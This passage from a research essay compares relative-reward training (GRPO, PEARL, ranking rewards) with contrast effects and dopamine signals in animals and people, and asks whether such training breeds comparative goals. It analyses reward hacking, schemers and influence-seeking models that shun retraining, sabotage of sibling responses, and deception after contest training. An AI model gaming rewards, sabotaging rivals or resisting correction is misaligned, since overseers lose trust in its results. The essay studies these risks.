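3. The model writes several continuations, which earn a high reward if they recover and a low one if they carry on cheating.
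4. The algorithm compares the continuations of the same opening with one another and updates only the newly written tokens.

A model that cheats once in 1,000 attempts from a clean start might cheat half the time after an opening that already cites the hint. The push against cheating would then be 250 times as large after that opening. Drawing extra samples from clean starts was less effective. In the insecure-code experiment, PEARL and GRPO both used 24 responses per prompt, but PEARL started 16 of them from such openings while GRPO used only clean starts. PEARL left less misconduct after retraining.

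The saved openings alone did not prevent cheating from returning. When He and colleagues used them for supervised training, with a correction after each one, cheating rose to 35.4% after retraining, about the same as with ordinary supervised training. PEARL kept the rate to 21.8%, partly because it started lower. Its 2.0% starting rate amounts to only two or three test questions, and retraining multiplied the odds of cheating by about 14, more than after GRPO. On Qwen3-4B, supervised training on correct answers resisted retraining on 2,000 examples of cheating better than PEARL did.

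## Contrast effects and relative reward in animals and people

Animals and people also respond to a reward partly by comparing it with other rewards. In 1928, the psychologist Otto Tinklepaugh let monkeys watch him hide a piece of banana under one of two cups. After a short delay, they could lift a cup and take the food. On some trials, he had secretly replaced the banana with lettuce. Monkeys that readily ate lettuce when they had seen him hide it often left it untouched after a swap, searched around the cups and sometimes shrieked at the people watching.

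Elliott reported a similar effect in rats the same year, as *Behavioural responses to unexpected changes in reward quality* (2018) recounts. Rats that had run a maze for bran mash slowed down and entered more blind alleys when the reward changed to sunflower seeds. They became slower than a control group that had received seeds all along. The slowing alone might only have shown that rats like seeds less than mash. Psychologists call the drop below the control group's performance successive negative contrast.

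### Crespi's runway and the dispute over elation

Leo Crespi (1942) tested how rats respond to increases and decreases in the amount of food. In the usual textbook account, his rats ran down an alley once a day for 1, 16 or 256 small pellets, and after about 20 days every rat received 16. Rats that had been getting 256 soon ran more slowly than those that had always received 16, and rats that had been getting one ran faster. Crespi called the slowing depression and the speeding up elation. Daniel (2025), in *Are mice a bad model for successive negative contrast?*, notes that the slowing built up gradually and peaked four to six trials after the change.

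Researchers soon disputed the elation effect, now called positive contrast. Crespi had stopped running his control rats when the rewards changed, so he compared the other rats with an estimate of the controls' final speed. Kenneth Spence objected in 1956 that the rats with increased rewards might have run faster only because they had more practice. Di Lollo and Lumsden (1962), in *The Crespi Effect*, repeated the experiment with five groups of six rats and kept the controls running. Rabin (1975), in *Effects of varying sucrose reinforcers and amobarbital sodium on positive contrast*, cites their study among those suggesting that positive contrast is harder to reproduce than negative contrast.

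Rabin also pointed out that in most successful demonstrations, the rats had received the larger reward earlier, so their extra speed might reflect relief from a frustrating period of small rewards. She tested 48 rats without that history. One group always received 200 licks of a 20% sucrose solution. The other three started with fewer licks, weaker sucrose or both, and moved to the same reward as the first group after 60 trials. All three then ran faster than the first group. In another 24 rats, the sedative amobarbital eliminated the effect, which Rabin took as evidence that an emotional reaction causes it.

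She reports that the rats with increased rewards were already faster near the goal on the first trial after the change. As Daniel observes about runway experiments, a rat makes that run before it reaches the new reward, so the early difference must have had some other cause. Her result is weaker because that cause might also have contributed to the later difference.

Positive contrast is also easy to miss. As *Positive and negative incentive contrasts lead to relative value perception in ants* (2019) explains, an animal already running near top speed can't speed up much, and animals may be wary of unfamiliar food even if it is better. By the early 1980s, the evidence on balance suggested that the effect was real, especially with delayed rewards or long runways.

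### How long negative contrast lasts

Charles Flaherty and others later studied contrast mainly by measuring how much rats drink. In the standard procedure that Daniel describes, rats get 32% sucrose for five minutes a day over ten days, then 4% sucrose for five days. At first they drink less of the 4% solution than rats that have only ever had that solution, but their intake recovers over three to five days.

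Whether negative contrast appears depends on what researchers measure. Flaherty and Caprio (1976) reduced the sucrose at the end of a runway. According to Papini (2014), in *Diversity of Adjustments to Reward Downshifts in Vertebrates*, the rats licked less than the controls but did not run more slowly. Rats usually do run more slowly when the reward is food pellets, and nobody has explained the difference. Damage to the nucleus accumbens, a brain region involved in motivation, eliminated contrast in running near the goal but not in drinking. Damage to the taste area of the thalamus eliminated contrast in drinking but not in running. Negative contrast therefore seems to have more than one mechanism, even in rats.

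Contrast effects also differ between species. Goldfish adjust to a smaller reward gradually or not at all, and do not drop below the control group. Daniel used the rat procedure on 64 mice and found no contrast. *Negative mood affects the expression of negative but not positive emotions* (2020) had reported that mice moved from 32% to 4% sucrose licked in shorter bursts than controls. Daniel objects that this study averaged each mouse's results over several sessions, which he says makes false positives more likely. Averaging repeated measurements of the same animal does not make false positives more likely if each animal counts only once, so the objection is weak and the two results still conflict.

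The effects of earlier rewards can outlast any visible difference in behavior. In *Reward magnitude shifts*, Wagner and Thomas trained one group of rats with large rewards and another with small ones, then gave both groups small rewards until they ran equally fast. When both groups then got large rewards, the rats first trained with large rewards sped up more quickly.

### Why a changing average is not enough

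An animal that only kept track of its average reward would not show contrast. The Rescorla–Wagner rule, a classic model of conditioning, updates the expected reward V after each trial by

change in V = α (r − V),

where r is the reward and α is the learning rate. Suppose the reward falls from 32 to 4 and α is 0.5. The expectation V then falls from 32 to 18, 11, 7.5 and 5.75. It approaches 4 from above, so it never drops below the expectation of an animal that has always received 4.

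The shortfall r − V looks more like contrast. It starts at −28 and shrinks to −14, −7 and −3.5, so a reaction to the shortfall itself would reduce drinking immediately and then fade. Explaining the slowing in running requires a further step because it peaks several trials later. Abram Amsel's frustration theory provides that step. An unexpectedly small reward causes an unpleasant reaction, and the animal learns to anticipate that reaction as it approaches the goal.

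Part of the effect may be a learned taste aversion rather than a comparison of amounts. Boakes, Badolato and Rehn (2024), in *Taste aversion learning during successive negative contrast*, switched rats from sucrose to less palatable solutions with a new taste. The rats developed an aversion to the new taste, which was weak for vanilla and clearer for a salty flavor.

The baseline in a policy-gradient update does not produce contrast on average. Suppose a policy runs 90% of the time, earning 4 for running and 0 for stopping, while its baseline is still 32 from an earlier period. With a learning rate of 1, each run lowers the logit for running by 2.8 and each stop raises it by 28.8. The average change is +0.36, the same as with an accurate baseline. Nine samples in ten push the policy away from running, so a short stretch of training could resemble Crespi's depression effect. On average, the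 larger updates from the rare stops offset this, whereas downshifted rats still run slower than controls.

### Dopamine neurons and prediction errors

In 1997, Schultz, Dayan and Montague proposed that dopamine neurons signal the difference between received and expected reward. In monkeys, these neurons fired a burst in response to unexpected juice. Once a light or sound had reliably preceded the juice, they fired at the cue and no longer responded to the juice. If the juice then failed to arrive, their firing dropped when the juice was due.

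The one-step prediction error from generalized advantage estimation reproduces this pattern:

δ = r + γ V(s′) − V(s).

When juice is unexpected, both predictions are zero, so δ equals the reward. When it is fully predicted, V(s) equals the reward and δ is zero. If predicted juice doesn't arrive, δ is −V(s). The cue produces a positive δ because it raises the prediction from zero.

Tobler, Fiorillo and Schultz (2005) found that dopamine neurons also adjust to the range of possible rewards. Monkeys learned from a picture which two volumes of juice were possible, each with a 50% chance. The larger volume increased firing and the smaller one reduced it, so the same volume could have either effect depending on the alternative. The difference in firing was about the same whether the two volumes were close together or far apart.

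GRPO's advantage, (r − μ)/σ, has the same properties. If the possible rewards are 1 and 3 drops, the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, so the rewards score −1 and +1. If they are 3 and 9 drops, the mean is 6 and the standard deviation is 3, so the scores are again −1 and +1. A reward of 3 drops therefore scores +1 in the first case and −1 in the second.

However, the neurons and the algorithms get their reference points from different places and use the result differently:

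| Signal | Compared with | Scaled by | What it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dopamine, on the 1997 and 2005 accounts | reward predicted from experience | range predicted from the cue | predictions and choices |
| PPO with a critic | critic's prediction | often the spread of advantages in the batch | the policy |
| GRPO | mean of responses to the same prompt | spread of rewards in that group | the policy |
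| Contrast in rats | earlier rewards | not established | vigor of running or drinking |

### A rival account of dopamine

Some neuroscientists now dispute the prediction-error account. Their alternative, ANCCR (adjusted net contingency for causal relations), is that animals learn by looking back from each reward to the events that might have caused it. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* (2026) explains that, on this view, dopamine conveys a causal association.

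ANCCR predicts that an animal learns more from each reward when rewards are further apart in time. With the parameters that best fit the data in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (2026), the model's learning rate is about 1.2% per reward when rewards come a minute apart and 11% when they come ten minutes apart. An animal would then learn about as much per hour from a few rewards as from many.

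A second piece of evidence comes from dopamine activity that ramps up as a reward approaches. *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* (2025) found that these ramps depended on the interval between trials, not on the delay from cue to reward. A prediction-error model can reproduce this if its discount factor changes with the interval, but according to the paper, no known principle would make it change that way.

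An experiment by Qian and colleagues supports the opposite conclusion. They weakened the link between a cue and a reward by adding extra rewards. Extra rewards that came without warning reduced the animals' response to the cue more than those that followed a different cue. Prediction-error models explain this easily, because unannounced rewards make the background predict reward. The share of rewards preceded by the original cue falls in both cases, so that measure does not by itself explain the difference.

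*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026) replies that animals may treat the two cues as equivalent. Every reward would then still follow "a cue", which would protect the original association. This is plausible, but it requires an extra assumption to fit a result that the standard account already explains. A fairer test would use cues that animals rarely confuse, such as a smell and a sound.

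### People who learn in separate contexts

People can carry relative values from one context into another. *Action repetition biases choice in context-dependent decision-making* (2025) describes the usual experiment. Participants first learn by trial and error to choose between A and B in one context and between C and D in another. They then enter a transfer phase, where they choose between options from different pairs, such as B and C.

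Suppose that A is worth 75 cents on average and B 25 cents, while C is worth 7.5 cents and D 2.5 cents. Participants who remembered how much each option paid would prefer B to C. Bavard, Palminteri and colleagues found in *Reference-point centering and range-adaptation enhance human reinforcement learning* (2018) that people sometimes prefer the option with the lower expected value, as if they had learned how good each option was within its own pair. Researchers have proposed several rules for what people store:

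| Stored value | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average payment in cents | 75 | 25 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| Payment minus the pair's mean | +25 | −25 | +2.5 | −2.5 |
| Payment divided by the pair's total | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Position within the pair's range | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

All the relative rules predict that people will choose C over B. In the 2018 experiment, participants learned about as well in contexts where they could only lose money as in contexts with gains. This fits the subtraction of a reference point, because avoiding a loss then counts as a success. Participants also learned better when the amounts were large. Complete adaptation to the range would have removed that advantage, so the adaptation was probably partial.

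Dividing a reward by the total and measuring its position within the range often predict the same choices. Bavard and Palminteri tested the two rules against each other in *The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning* (2023) by varying the number of options as well as their range. For example, if two options are worth 80 and 20, the better one scores 0.8 under the division rule and 1 under the range rule. Adding a third option worth 50 lowers the first score to 0.53 but leaves the second at 1. Participants' choices contradicted the division rule and supported the range rule. Like the range rule, GRPO's formula gives the same result when a constant is added to every reward.

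The effect can be modest. In *Implicit Counterfactual Effect in Partial Feedback Reinforcement Learning* (2022), participants chose between two options of equal value. One had previously been paired with a much worse option, and the other with a slightly worse one. On their first such choice, 65% preferred the option that had been paired with the much worse one, as did 66% in a version that had also shown participants the outcomes of the options they rejected. Over four repetitions of the choice, the preference was no longer statistically significant in either version (p = 0.083 and 0.063). The paper suggests that participants may have relied more on absolute values for unfamiliar pairs.

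Another possible explanation, which doesn't require relative values, is that people favor what they have often chosen before. During learning, they choose the better option of each pair repeatedly and the worse one seldom, so repetition would make them prefer C to B. It could also explain the 65% figure, because the better option is easier to identify when its partner is much worse, and so people probably choose it more often. To rule this out, an experiment would have to equalize how often participants choose each option during learning.

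### Extinction and recovery

When a response is no longer rewarded, it gradually fades, which psychologists call extinction. The Rescorla–Wagner rule treats this as unlearning. Each unrewarded trial changes the expected reward V by −αV, so V shrinks to zero and nothing remains of the original learning.

*The computational nature of memory modification* calls this prediction wrong and describes three ways in which the response can return:

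- Spontaneous recovery: the response returns after time passes.
- Reinstatement: it returns after the animal receives the reward or shock on its own.
- Renewal: it returns when the animal goes back to the place where it first learned.

Campbell, Fixsen and Phillips, in *The reinstatement effect*, extinguished running in 24 rats, then placed the rats directly in the goal box and gave them 0, 5, 10 or 20 food pellets on each of four days. Every group given food ran faster again when tested with an empty goal box, and their speed depended on the amount they had received.

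*Extinction context is learned by pigeons, not given by the environment* (2025) reports that researchers have found renewal in people, rodents and pigeons. In human studies that do not involve fear, typically only 45–65% of participants show it, according to *Left Inferior Frontal Gyrus Participates in Mediating the Renewal Effect* (2020).

The usual explanation is that extinction leaves much of the original memory intact and adds an inhibitory memory tied to the place where extinction occurred. This resembles a gated behavior in a neural network. *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* (2022) attributes spontaneous recovery to the decay of this inhibition. If so, waiting should restore less of the response in a different place, where the inhibition had little effect to begin with.

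Under ANCCR, extinction might also fail to erase the link between a cue and a reward because the link is updated when rewards arrive, and none arrive during extinction. Giving rewards without the cue should then weaken the link more than withholding rewards does. Reinstatement complicates this idea, since free food revived the extinguished running in the experiment by Campbell and colleagues.

### Where the analogy ends

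An animal experiences its reward, and the experience affects what it does next. In an experiment by Amsel and Roussel, rats ran down one runway to food and then down a second runway to more food. When the first goal box was unexpectedly empty, they ran faster down the second runway. Amsel attributed the extra speed to frustration, and a later control experiment showed that it was not simply because rats that had eaten were less hungry.

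A negative advantage has no such effect on a language model while it writes. The training program computes the advantage after the response is finished and uses it only to change the weights. With GRPO, the model normally sees neither its advantage nor the other responses in the group. It could react to a disappointing result within a task only if something in its input, such as a failed test, revealed that result.

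An animal's extinguished response can recover with time alone, whereas a stored model's weights stay the same until someone trains or edits them. Changes of context are a closer parallel, because a different prompt can bring out behavior that training suppressed under other prompts.

Even in animals, learning about reward does not always involve a reaction like frustration. Papini finds evidence of an emotional component in mammals, but only sparse and inconsistent evidence in other vertebrates. The human experiments on separate contexts match policy-gradient training more closely, because their relative-value models do not involve emotion. A policy with one logit per option would show the same preference if it started with equal logits and trained on the two pairs separately. Training would lower B's logit and raise C's, so the policy would choose C over B, even though B's reward is more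 than three times as large.

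## Whether relative credit produces comparative goals

A comparative goal is a disposition to do better than some reference, such as one's own past results or those of other agents. An absolute goal is a disposition to reach a fixed standard or to do as well as possible. Suppose a model can choose between an outcome where it and another agent both score 9 and an outcome where it scores 7 and the other agent scores 3. A model with the absolute goal of scoring as high as possible chooses the first outcome, while a model with the comparative goal of outscoring the other agent chooses the second.

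Policy-gradient training strengthens a response according to how far its reward exceeds a baseline. A model trained this way might develop the goal of beating the baseline, or the comparison might only affect how quickly and reliably the model learns what the reward favors. The algebra supports the second possibility for most training, with a clear exception when one response can affect the rewards of others.

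### Identical updates for both goals

If a grader adds a constant c to every reward on a prompt, the group's mean rises by c as well, and each mean-centered advantage stays the same:

(rᵢ + c) − (μ + c) = rᵢ − μ.

The standard deviation doesn't change either. Rewards of 100 and 101 therefore train the same model as rewards of 0 and 1.

Suppose a model sometimes acts to "meet the standard" and sometimes to "do better than usual". If both motives lead to the same responses on every training prompt, they receive the same rewards and advantages, so no baseline can favor one over the other. Plain REINFORCE also assigns relative credit, because its expected update is probability times advantage even with a baseline of zero. If relative credit were enough to create comparative goals, every policy-gradient method would create them.

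Graded rewards can separate the two motives. If the standard is 7 out of 10, a model with the goal of meeting the standard stops at 7, while one with the goal of doing better than usual continues to 8 and 9 and earns more reward. But a model with the absolute goal of doing as well as possible would also continue past 7.

The mix of motives can change even when rewards are equal. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (2026) treats a policy as a mixture of cognitive patterns, each with its own logit. In one example, two patterns succeed equally often in training but behave differently elsewhere. Runs that started with different mixes of the two had indistinguishable training curves but generalized differently.

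Each pattern's expected update is its probability times its advantage, so the more common of two patterns with equal advantages grows faster. Suppose a model acts on an absolute motive 20% of the time and on a comparative motive 5% of the time. It always succeeds when it acts on either motive and fails the other 75% of the time. With exact gradients, the ratio of absolute to comparative grows from 4:1 to about 51:1 by the time the pass rate reaches 99%. If the starting rates were swapped, the ratio would favor the comparative motive by the same amount.

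Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, prove that this ratio always grows in favor of the pattern that starts ahead. To demonstrate selection between patterns in a language model, they taught the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to answer half the time as "Alice", who solves questions labeled A and refuses those labeled B, and half the time as "Bob", who does the reverse. Reinforcement learning on A questions alone selected the Alice pattern, including its refusals. Accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A questions and fell from 40% to zero on B questions, although the underlying questions were identical.

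With sampled updates, chance in the early draws can determine which motive prevails when they start out equally common. Once every response succeeds, subtracting the mean keeps the mix of motives from changing, while with a baseline of zero the mix drifts until one motive has nearly disappeared. The baseline can therefore affect which motive survives a particular run, but it doesn't systematically favor comparative motives.

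### Reward as reinforcement

Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that reward strengthens the computations that led to it and does not automatically become the model's goal. He calls a system a reward optimizer if it would reliably choose getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. Suppose a trainer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a bin. The reward strengthens computations such as recognizing trash and reaching for it. It strengthens the thought "get the button pressed" only if that thought was already helping to produce the behavior.

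The same reasoning applies to advantages. A positive advantage can strengthen a computation such as "estimate how well other attempts will do, then exceed that" only if the computation is active while the model generates its response. There is no particular reason for it to be active under GRPO, because the model's input normally includes neither the other responses nor the advantage of its own response.

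Turner argues that selecting for reward selects equally for everything that accompanies reward. If the goal in a maze is the only red object, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects as for reaching the goal. Similarly, a response with a positive advantage has always beaten the average, but on a pass/fail task it has also solved the problem. By this argument, training that selects for above-average responses need not select for wanting to be above average.

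His argument is weaker for language models than for the robot. He expected computations about reward to develop only after other computations had, and he acknowledged that he had not analyzed what pretraining changes. A pretrained model has already been trained on text about rewards, rankings and rivals. Its responses may include thoughts about beating others from the start of reinforcement learning, and training will strengthen those thoughts if those responses score well.

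Turner also limits his claim to policy-gradient methods such as PPO and REINFORCE. *When is reward ever the optimization target* relays the writer Gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. That objection is strongest for systems that plan by searching for actions with high predicted reward. An ordinary policy-gradient update does not require such a search.

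### Selection depends on the gap

Mallen and Shlegeris give a more general account in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), in which a cognitive pattern gains influence to the extent that it causes behavior that gets the pattern selected. If some of the tests for a coding task are wrong, a motive to pass every test gets more reward than a motive to write correct code, so training favors the first.

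Mallen and Shlegeris describe three groups of motives that could each produce the behavior training selects most strongly. Fitness-seekers want reward or something else closely tied to being selected. Schemers want to be selected as a means to a further goal. The third group is a patchwork of narrower motives that together earn a high reward. Which group emerges also depends on what they call implicit priors, including habits learned in pretraining and any tendency of training to favor simple goals or short reasoning.

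On this account, a comparative motive spreads only if it leads to better-scoring behavior than its rivals or has such a prior on its side. *Physics of RL* (2026) gives a toy model of the first condition, applied to reward-seeking. In each training environment, the model reasons about how to get reward with probability p, and then earns s_R on average. Otherwise it relies on local habits and earns s_L. The expected reward is

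p s_R + (1 − p) s_L,

so the logit of p changes in proportion to

p(1 − p)(s_R − s_L).

The update depends only on the gap in skill between the strategies. If p is 1%, it raises reward-seeking by 0.00099 times the learning rate whether the skills are 0.6 and 0.5 or 0.9 and 0.8.

The gap can close before p has risen much, because each strategy improves only when the model uses it. Suppose p is 1%, and skill is 0.6 for reward-seeking and 0.5 for local habits. If both are equally easy to learn, local habits initially improve about 100 times as fast. Reward-seeking can still win in a single environment if local habits improve slowly or reward-seeking improves very quickly with practice.

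Training on many environments can turn a model into a reward-seeker if reasoning about reward transfers between environments and local habits do not. The more often the model reasons about reward at the start, the fewer environments this takes. The relation is nearly a straight line on a log-log plot.

These results rest on the strong assumptions that every response either seeks reward or doesn't, that both strategies can eventually reach a perfect score, and that improving one does not improve the other. They also assume that transfer between environments adds up linearly and that training covers all environments at once until nothing changes. *Physics of RL* calls some of these assumptions unrealistic and proposes testing them in small language models.

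The model does not directly cover comparative goals, but one can apply it to them by replacing reward-seeking with comparison. A habit of asking "where would other attempts go wrong?" might improve answers in many environments and spread because it raised the reward. Subtracting a baseline would not widen the reward gap between attempts that use the habit and attempts that don't.

### Reward, return and influence

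In Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), Mallen divides fitness-seekers by their goals. One kind seeks a high reward for the whole episode, another seeks only a high return on its current action, and a third seeks to keep its influence over the model's behavior, even if that means less reward.

With a single reward at the end and no discounting, every action has the same return, so the first two motives lead to the same behavior. They can lead to different behavior when actions receive different rewards, as in methods that credit progress turn by turn. Developers could distinguish the first motive from the third with what Mallen calls an honest test, which credibly offers a high reward for harmful or useless behavior. A reward-seeking model would accept the offer even though it expects the developers to retrain it afterward, while an influence-seeking model would decline in order to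 stay in use.

Mallen also suggests that clipping can make the incentives of actions in the same episode conflict slightly. PPO's clip restricts rare tokens more than common ones, so two tokens with the same positive advantage can receive different total reinforcement. Once a token reaches its limit, a higher return no longer adds reinforcement, which might favor motives aimed at influence rather than return. He also finds it plausible that the model would still care about return, but not much about very large amounts of it. No experiment in the essay tests either possibility.

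In his appendix, Mallen describes "zero-sum reward seekers", whose motive is the closest to a comparative goal. These models seek high reward relative to what other attempts at the same or similar inputs receive. Mallen expects GRPO to select for this motive if one attempt finds a way to sabotage the others, and he thinks these models might be less likely to collude.

### Sabotage within a group

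The claim about GRPO follows from the formula for the mean-centered advantage:

Âᵢ = rᵢ − (r₁ + … + r_G)/G.

Raising the reward for response i by one unit raises its advantage by (G − 1)/G and lowers each sibling's by 1/G. In a group of eight, its advantage rises by 0.875 and each sibling's falls by 0.125. Lowering all seven siblings' rewards by one unit each would also raise its advantage by 0.875.

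Using the group's mean reward as a baseline is harmless in ordinary training, because the model writes each response separately and none can affect another. If the responses come from agents that share a server or a file system, one agent's actions can change the others' rewards. The group mean then depends on the action being scored and is no longer a valid baseline.

Suppose sabotage costs an agent 0.05 of its own reward and costs each of its seven siblings 0.1. The effect on the saboteur's advantage depends on the baseline:

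| Baseline | Weight on own reward | Weight on each sibling's reward | Change from sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed number | 1 | 0 | −0.05 |
| Mean of the other responses (RLOO) | 1 | −1/7 | +0.05 |
| Group mean | 7/8 | −1/8 | +0.044 |

With a fixed baseline, training makes sabotage rarer, but only because sabotage lowers the saboteur's own reward. Subtracting the group mean makes sabotage more common, and if all eight agents eventually do it, each loses 0.75 in reward. Subtracting the mean also penalizes help. If an agent raises each sibling's reward by 0.1 without changing its own, its advantage falls by 0.0875.

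Dividing by the standard deviation can make the incentive much larger. When all eight agents pass, every advantage is zero. An agent that makes the other seven fail gets +2.65. If it makes only one fail, it and the other six successful agents each get +0.38.

A difference reward does not create this incentive, because it subtracts something the agent cannot change. Mallen suggests that methods with a critic might also select for behavior that harms attempts at similar inputs, since those attempts inform the critic's predictions. The algebra supports this less clearly, because if the harm lowers only later predictions, those predictions remain valid baselines and do not change the average of later updates. The lowered predictions could still make the model commit early to whatever it already does often.

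When training has reinforced sabotage, the model may have learned a general goal of being ahead, or it may have learned only to delete certain files on a shared server. Testing it in a new setting, with a different way to harm a rival, would help to distinguish these possibilities.

### Choosing between tasks

The two motives also lead to different choices when a model chooses its own tasks. Suppose it can attempt an easy problem, which it solves 90% of the time, or a hard one, which it solves 20% of the time. If it picks each half the time, its average reward is 0.55. Choosing the easy problem then has an advantage of +0.35 and choosing the hard one −0.35, so training favors the easy problem, which brings more reward.

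A model that wanted to exceed expectations would have no such preference, because its results on both problems would equal the pass rate on average. If it cared mainly about large positive surprises, it would prefer the hard problem. Relative credit, correctly applied, therefore works against this comparative motive.

A faulty baseline could change that. If an algorithm used the chosen problem's pass rate as the baseline for crediting the choice, the average credit for either choice would be zero. If it also discarded failures, the average credit would be 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the easy problem and 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for the hard one, so training would favor choosing the hard problem, where success is less expected.

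A policy that prefers the better option of a poor pair, as people sometimes do, need not have any wish to beat a rival.

### Rankings and contests

Sometimes the reward itself is a comparison. *ArenaRL* (2026) replaces separate scores with rankings of the attempts at one task. In its round-robin version, an attempt's reward is the fraction of the other attempts it beats. Without ties, the average reward is always one half, however good the attempts are.

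Relative credit need not produce a comparative goal. If each attempt's quality depends only on the attempt itself, the best way to outscore the others is to do the task well, so the goals "write the best answer" and "beat the others" lead to the same responses.

Using rankings as rewards changes which responses training strengthens. Suppose four responses have qualities of 1, 2, 3 and 10. The mean is 4, so the response with quality 3 has an advantage of −1. If the rewards are win rates instead, that response beats two of the other three. Its win rate is 0.67 and the mean is 0.5, so its advantage is +0.17. Rankings don't measure the margin of victory, so they favor frequent small wins over rare large ones. For example, suppose one strategy always produces quality 5, and another produces quality 4 60% of the time and quality 20 otherwise. The first wins 60% of their contests, although the second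 has an average quality of 10.4.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tournament-GRPO*, compared ways of turning a judge's opinions into rewards. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to write research reports, keeping the model, data and judge the same. In their method, eight reports on one question compete in repeated knockout rounds and collect a point for each win. After two passes through the data, the overall scores were:

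| Reward | Overall score |
|---|---|
| GRPO, one separate score per report | 32.1 |
| GRPO, separate scores for each criterion | 41.2 |
| GDPO, separate scores for each criterion | 50.7 |
| Win rate over all pairs | 50.6 |
| Tournament, ten settings | 46.0 to 55.1 |

The best tournament setting led the best method with separate scores by 4.4 points, but it was the best of ten, and the same model supplied the training rewards and judged the tests. The experiment measured the quality of the reports but did not test whether the trained models would sacrifice quality, or harm a rival's report, to win.

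In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) measured how models behaved after training on a contest. An audience of 20 simulated people chose between two messages about the same product, political candidate or news story, and the model then trained on the message that the majority preferred. In one variant, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. The rate of harmful content rose in 18 of 20 comparisons across two models, two training methods and five measures of such content.

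Most of the increases were small in absolute terms. Qwen's sales pitches misrepresented the product 0.91% of the time before training and 1.43% after training with the simpler method, although the trained model's win rate against the untrained one was only 50.08%. In social media posts, disinformation rose from 1.66% to as much as 4.79% with Qwen but fell from 7.78% to as little as 5.53% with Llama.

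The increases may have a cause other than the contest. A misleading pitch can also earn a higher rating when the audience sees it alone, and training on such ratings would reinforce it. Isolating the effect of competition would require training a matched model on separate ratings from the same audience. The tests also measured only deception and other harmful content, and a model can deceive customers without wanting to beat a rival.

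The evidence from games is mixed. *SPIRAL* (2025) found that playing zero-sum games against copies of itself gave a model reasoning skills that transferred to other tasks. In *MARSHAL* (2025), a model trained only on competitive games did about as well in a competitive multi-agent system as one trained on both competitive and cooperative games, but significantly worse in a cooperative system. Both systems were tested on ordinary reasoning benchmarks, so the model may have lacked practice at working with others rather than acquired competitive goals.

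### The same reward with different normalization

The experiment in Bereket and Leskovec (2025), *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, comes closest to testing relative credit itself, because it keeps the reward fixed and changes how the algorithm computes advantages. They trained models to predict the probability of uncertain events. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model had given to the actual outcome, so honest probabilities earn the most on average.

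They trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 to predict whether disabling a gene would strongly affect a cell. The table gives the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies, along with the accuracy of the yes-or-no answer:

| Method | Calibration gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PPO (critic) | 0.038 | 67% |
| RLOO (mean of the other responses) | 0.040 | 68% |
| GRPO without division by σ | 0.036 | 68% |
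| GRPO | 0.292 | 67% |

Changing the baseline made almost no difference, while dividing by the standard deviation made the model extremely overconfident. In a simpler simulation, GRPO pushed every prediction to the lowest or highest value available.

For example, suppose an event happens 70% of the time, and half of a large group of responses predict 70% while the other half predict 90%. When the event happens, the 90% predictions have an advantage of +0.13. When it doesn't, they have −0.55. Their average advantage is 0.7 × 0.13 − 0.3 × 0.55, or about −0.08, so training correctly makes them rarer. Dividing by the standard deviation turns the two advantages into +1 and −1, and the average becomes +0.4. The division removes the size of the difference between scores, as a ranking would, so training makes the 90% predictions more common because they score higher more often, even though they score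 much lower when the event doesn't happen.

*AlphaBet* (2026), which trains agents to forecast events, keeps the group mean but drops the division for this reason. It proves that the division leaves the best report unchanged only if the scores have the same spread under every possible outcome.

Normalization can therefore change what a model learns to do, even when the underlying reward stays the same. In this case, it led to overconfidence. A model could become overconfident without having a goal about how its forecasts compare with anyone else's, and Bereket and Leskovec did not test for such a goal.

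### An experiment that would isolate the baseline

No experiment found so far varies only the baseline and then tests for comparative goals. Such an experiment could adapt the method of Barzdukas and colleagues. Researchers would start with a model that acts on an absolute motive in half of its responses and a comparative motive in the other half, and that does equally well on the training tasks with either. They would then train copies of the model on the same prompts and rewards, each with a different advantage estimate: one using a fixed baseline, one a critic, one the mean of the other responses, and two the group mean, with and without division by the standard deviation.

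Each setting would need many runs, because early luck can decide which motive survives. The researchers would also have to match the average update size, so that a difference in learning speed was not mistaken for a difference in goals. They could repeat the runs with a model that had learned neither motive to test whether training creates comparative goals or only selects existing ones.

After training, each model would face choices unlike its training tasks. It might choose between every agent scoring 9 and scoring 7 itself while another agent scores 3, or it might be able to accept a small loss to lower another agent's score. One further group of runs would base rewards on contests, and another would let the responses interfere with one another.

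If the invariance argument is right, the choice of baseline should make no systematic difference when the responses are independent and the motives earn equal rewards. If responses can interfere with each other, sabotage should spread when the algorithm subtracts their mean reward, but not when it subtracts a fixed baseline and sabotage lowers a response's own reward. A consistent preference for the 7-to-3 lead after ordinary group-relative training, but not after training with a fixed baseline, would be strong evidence against the argument.
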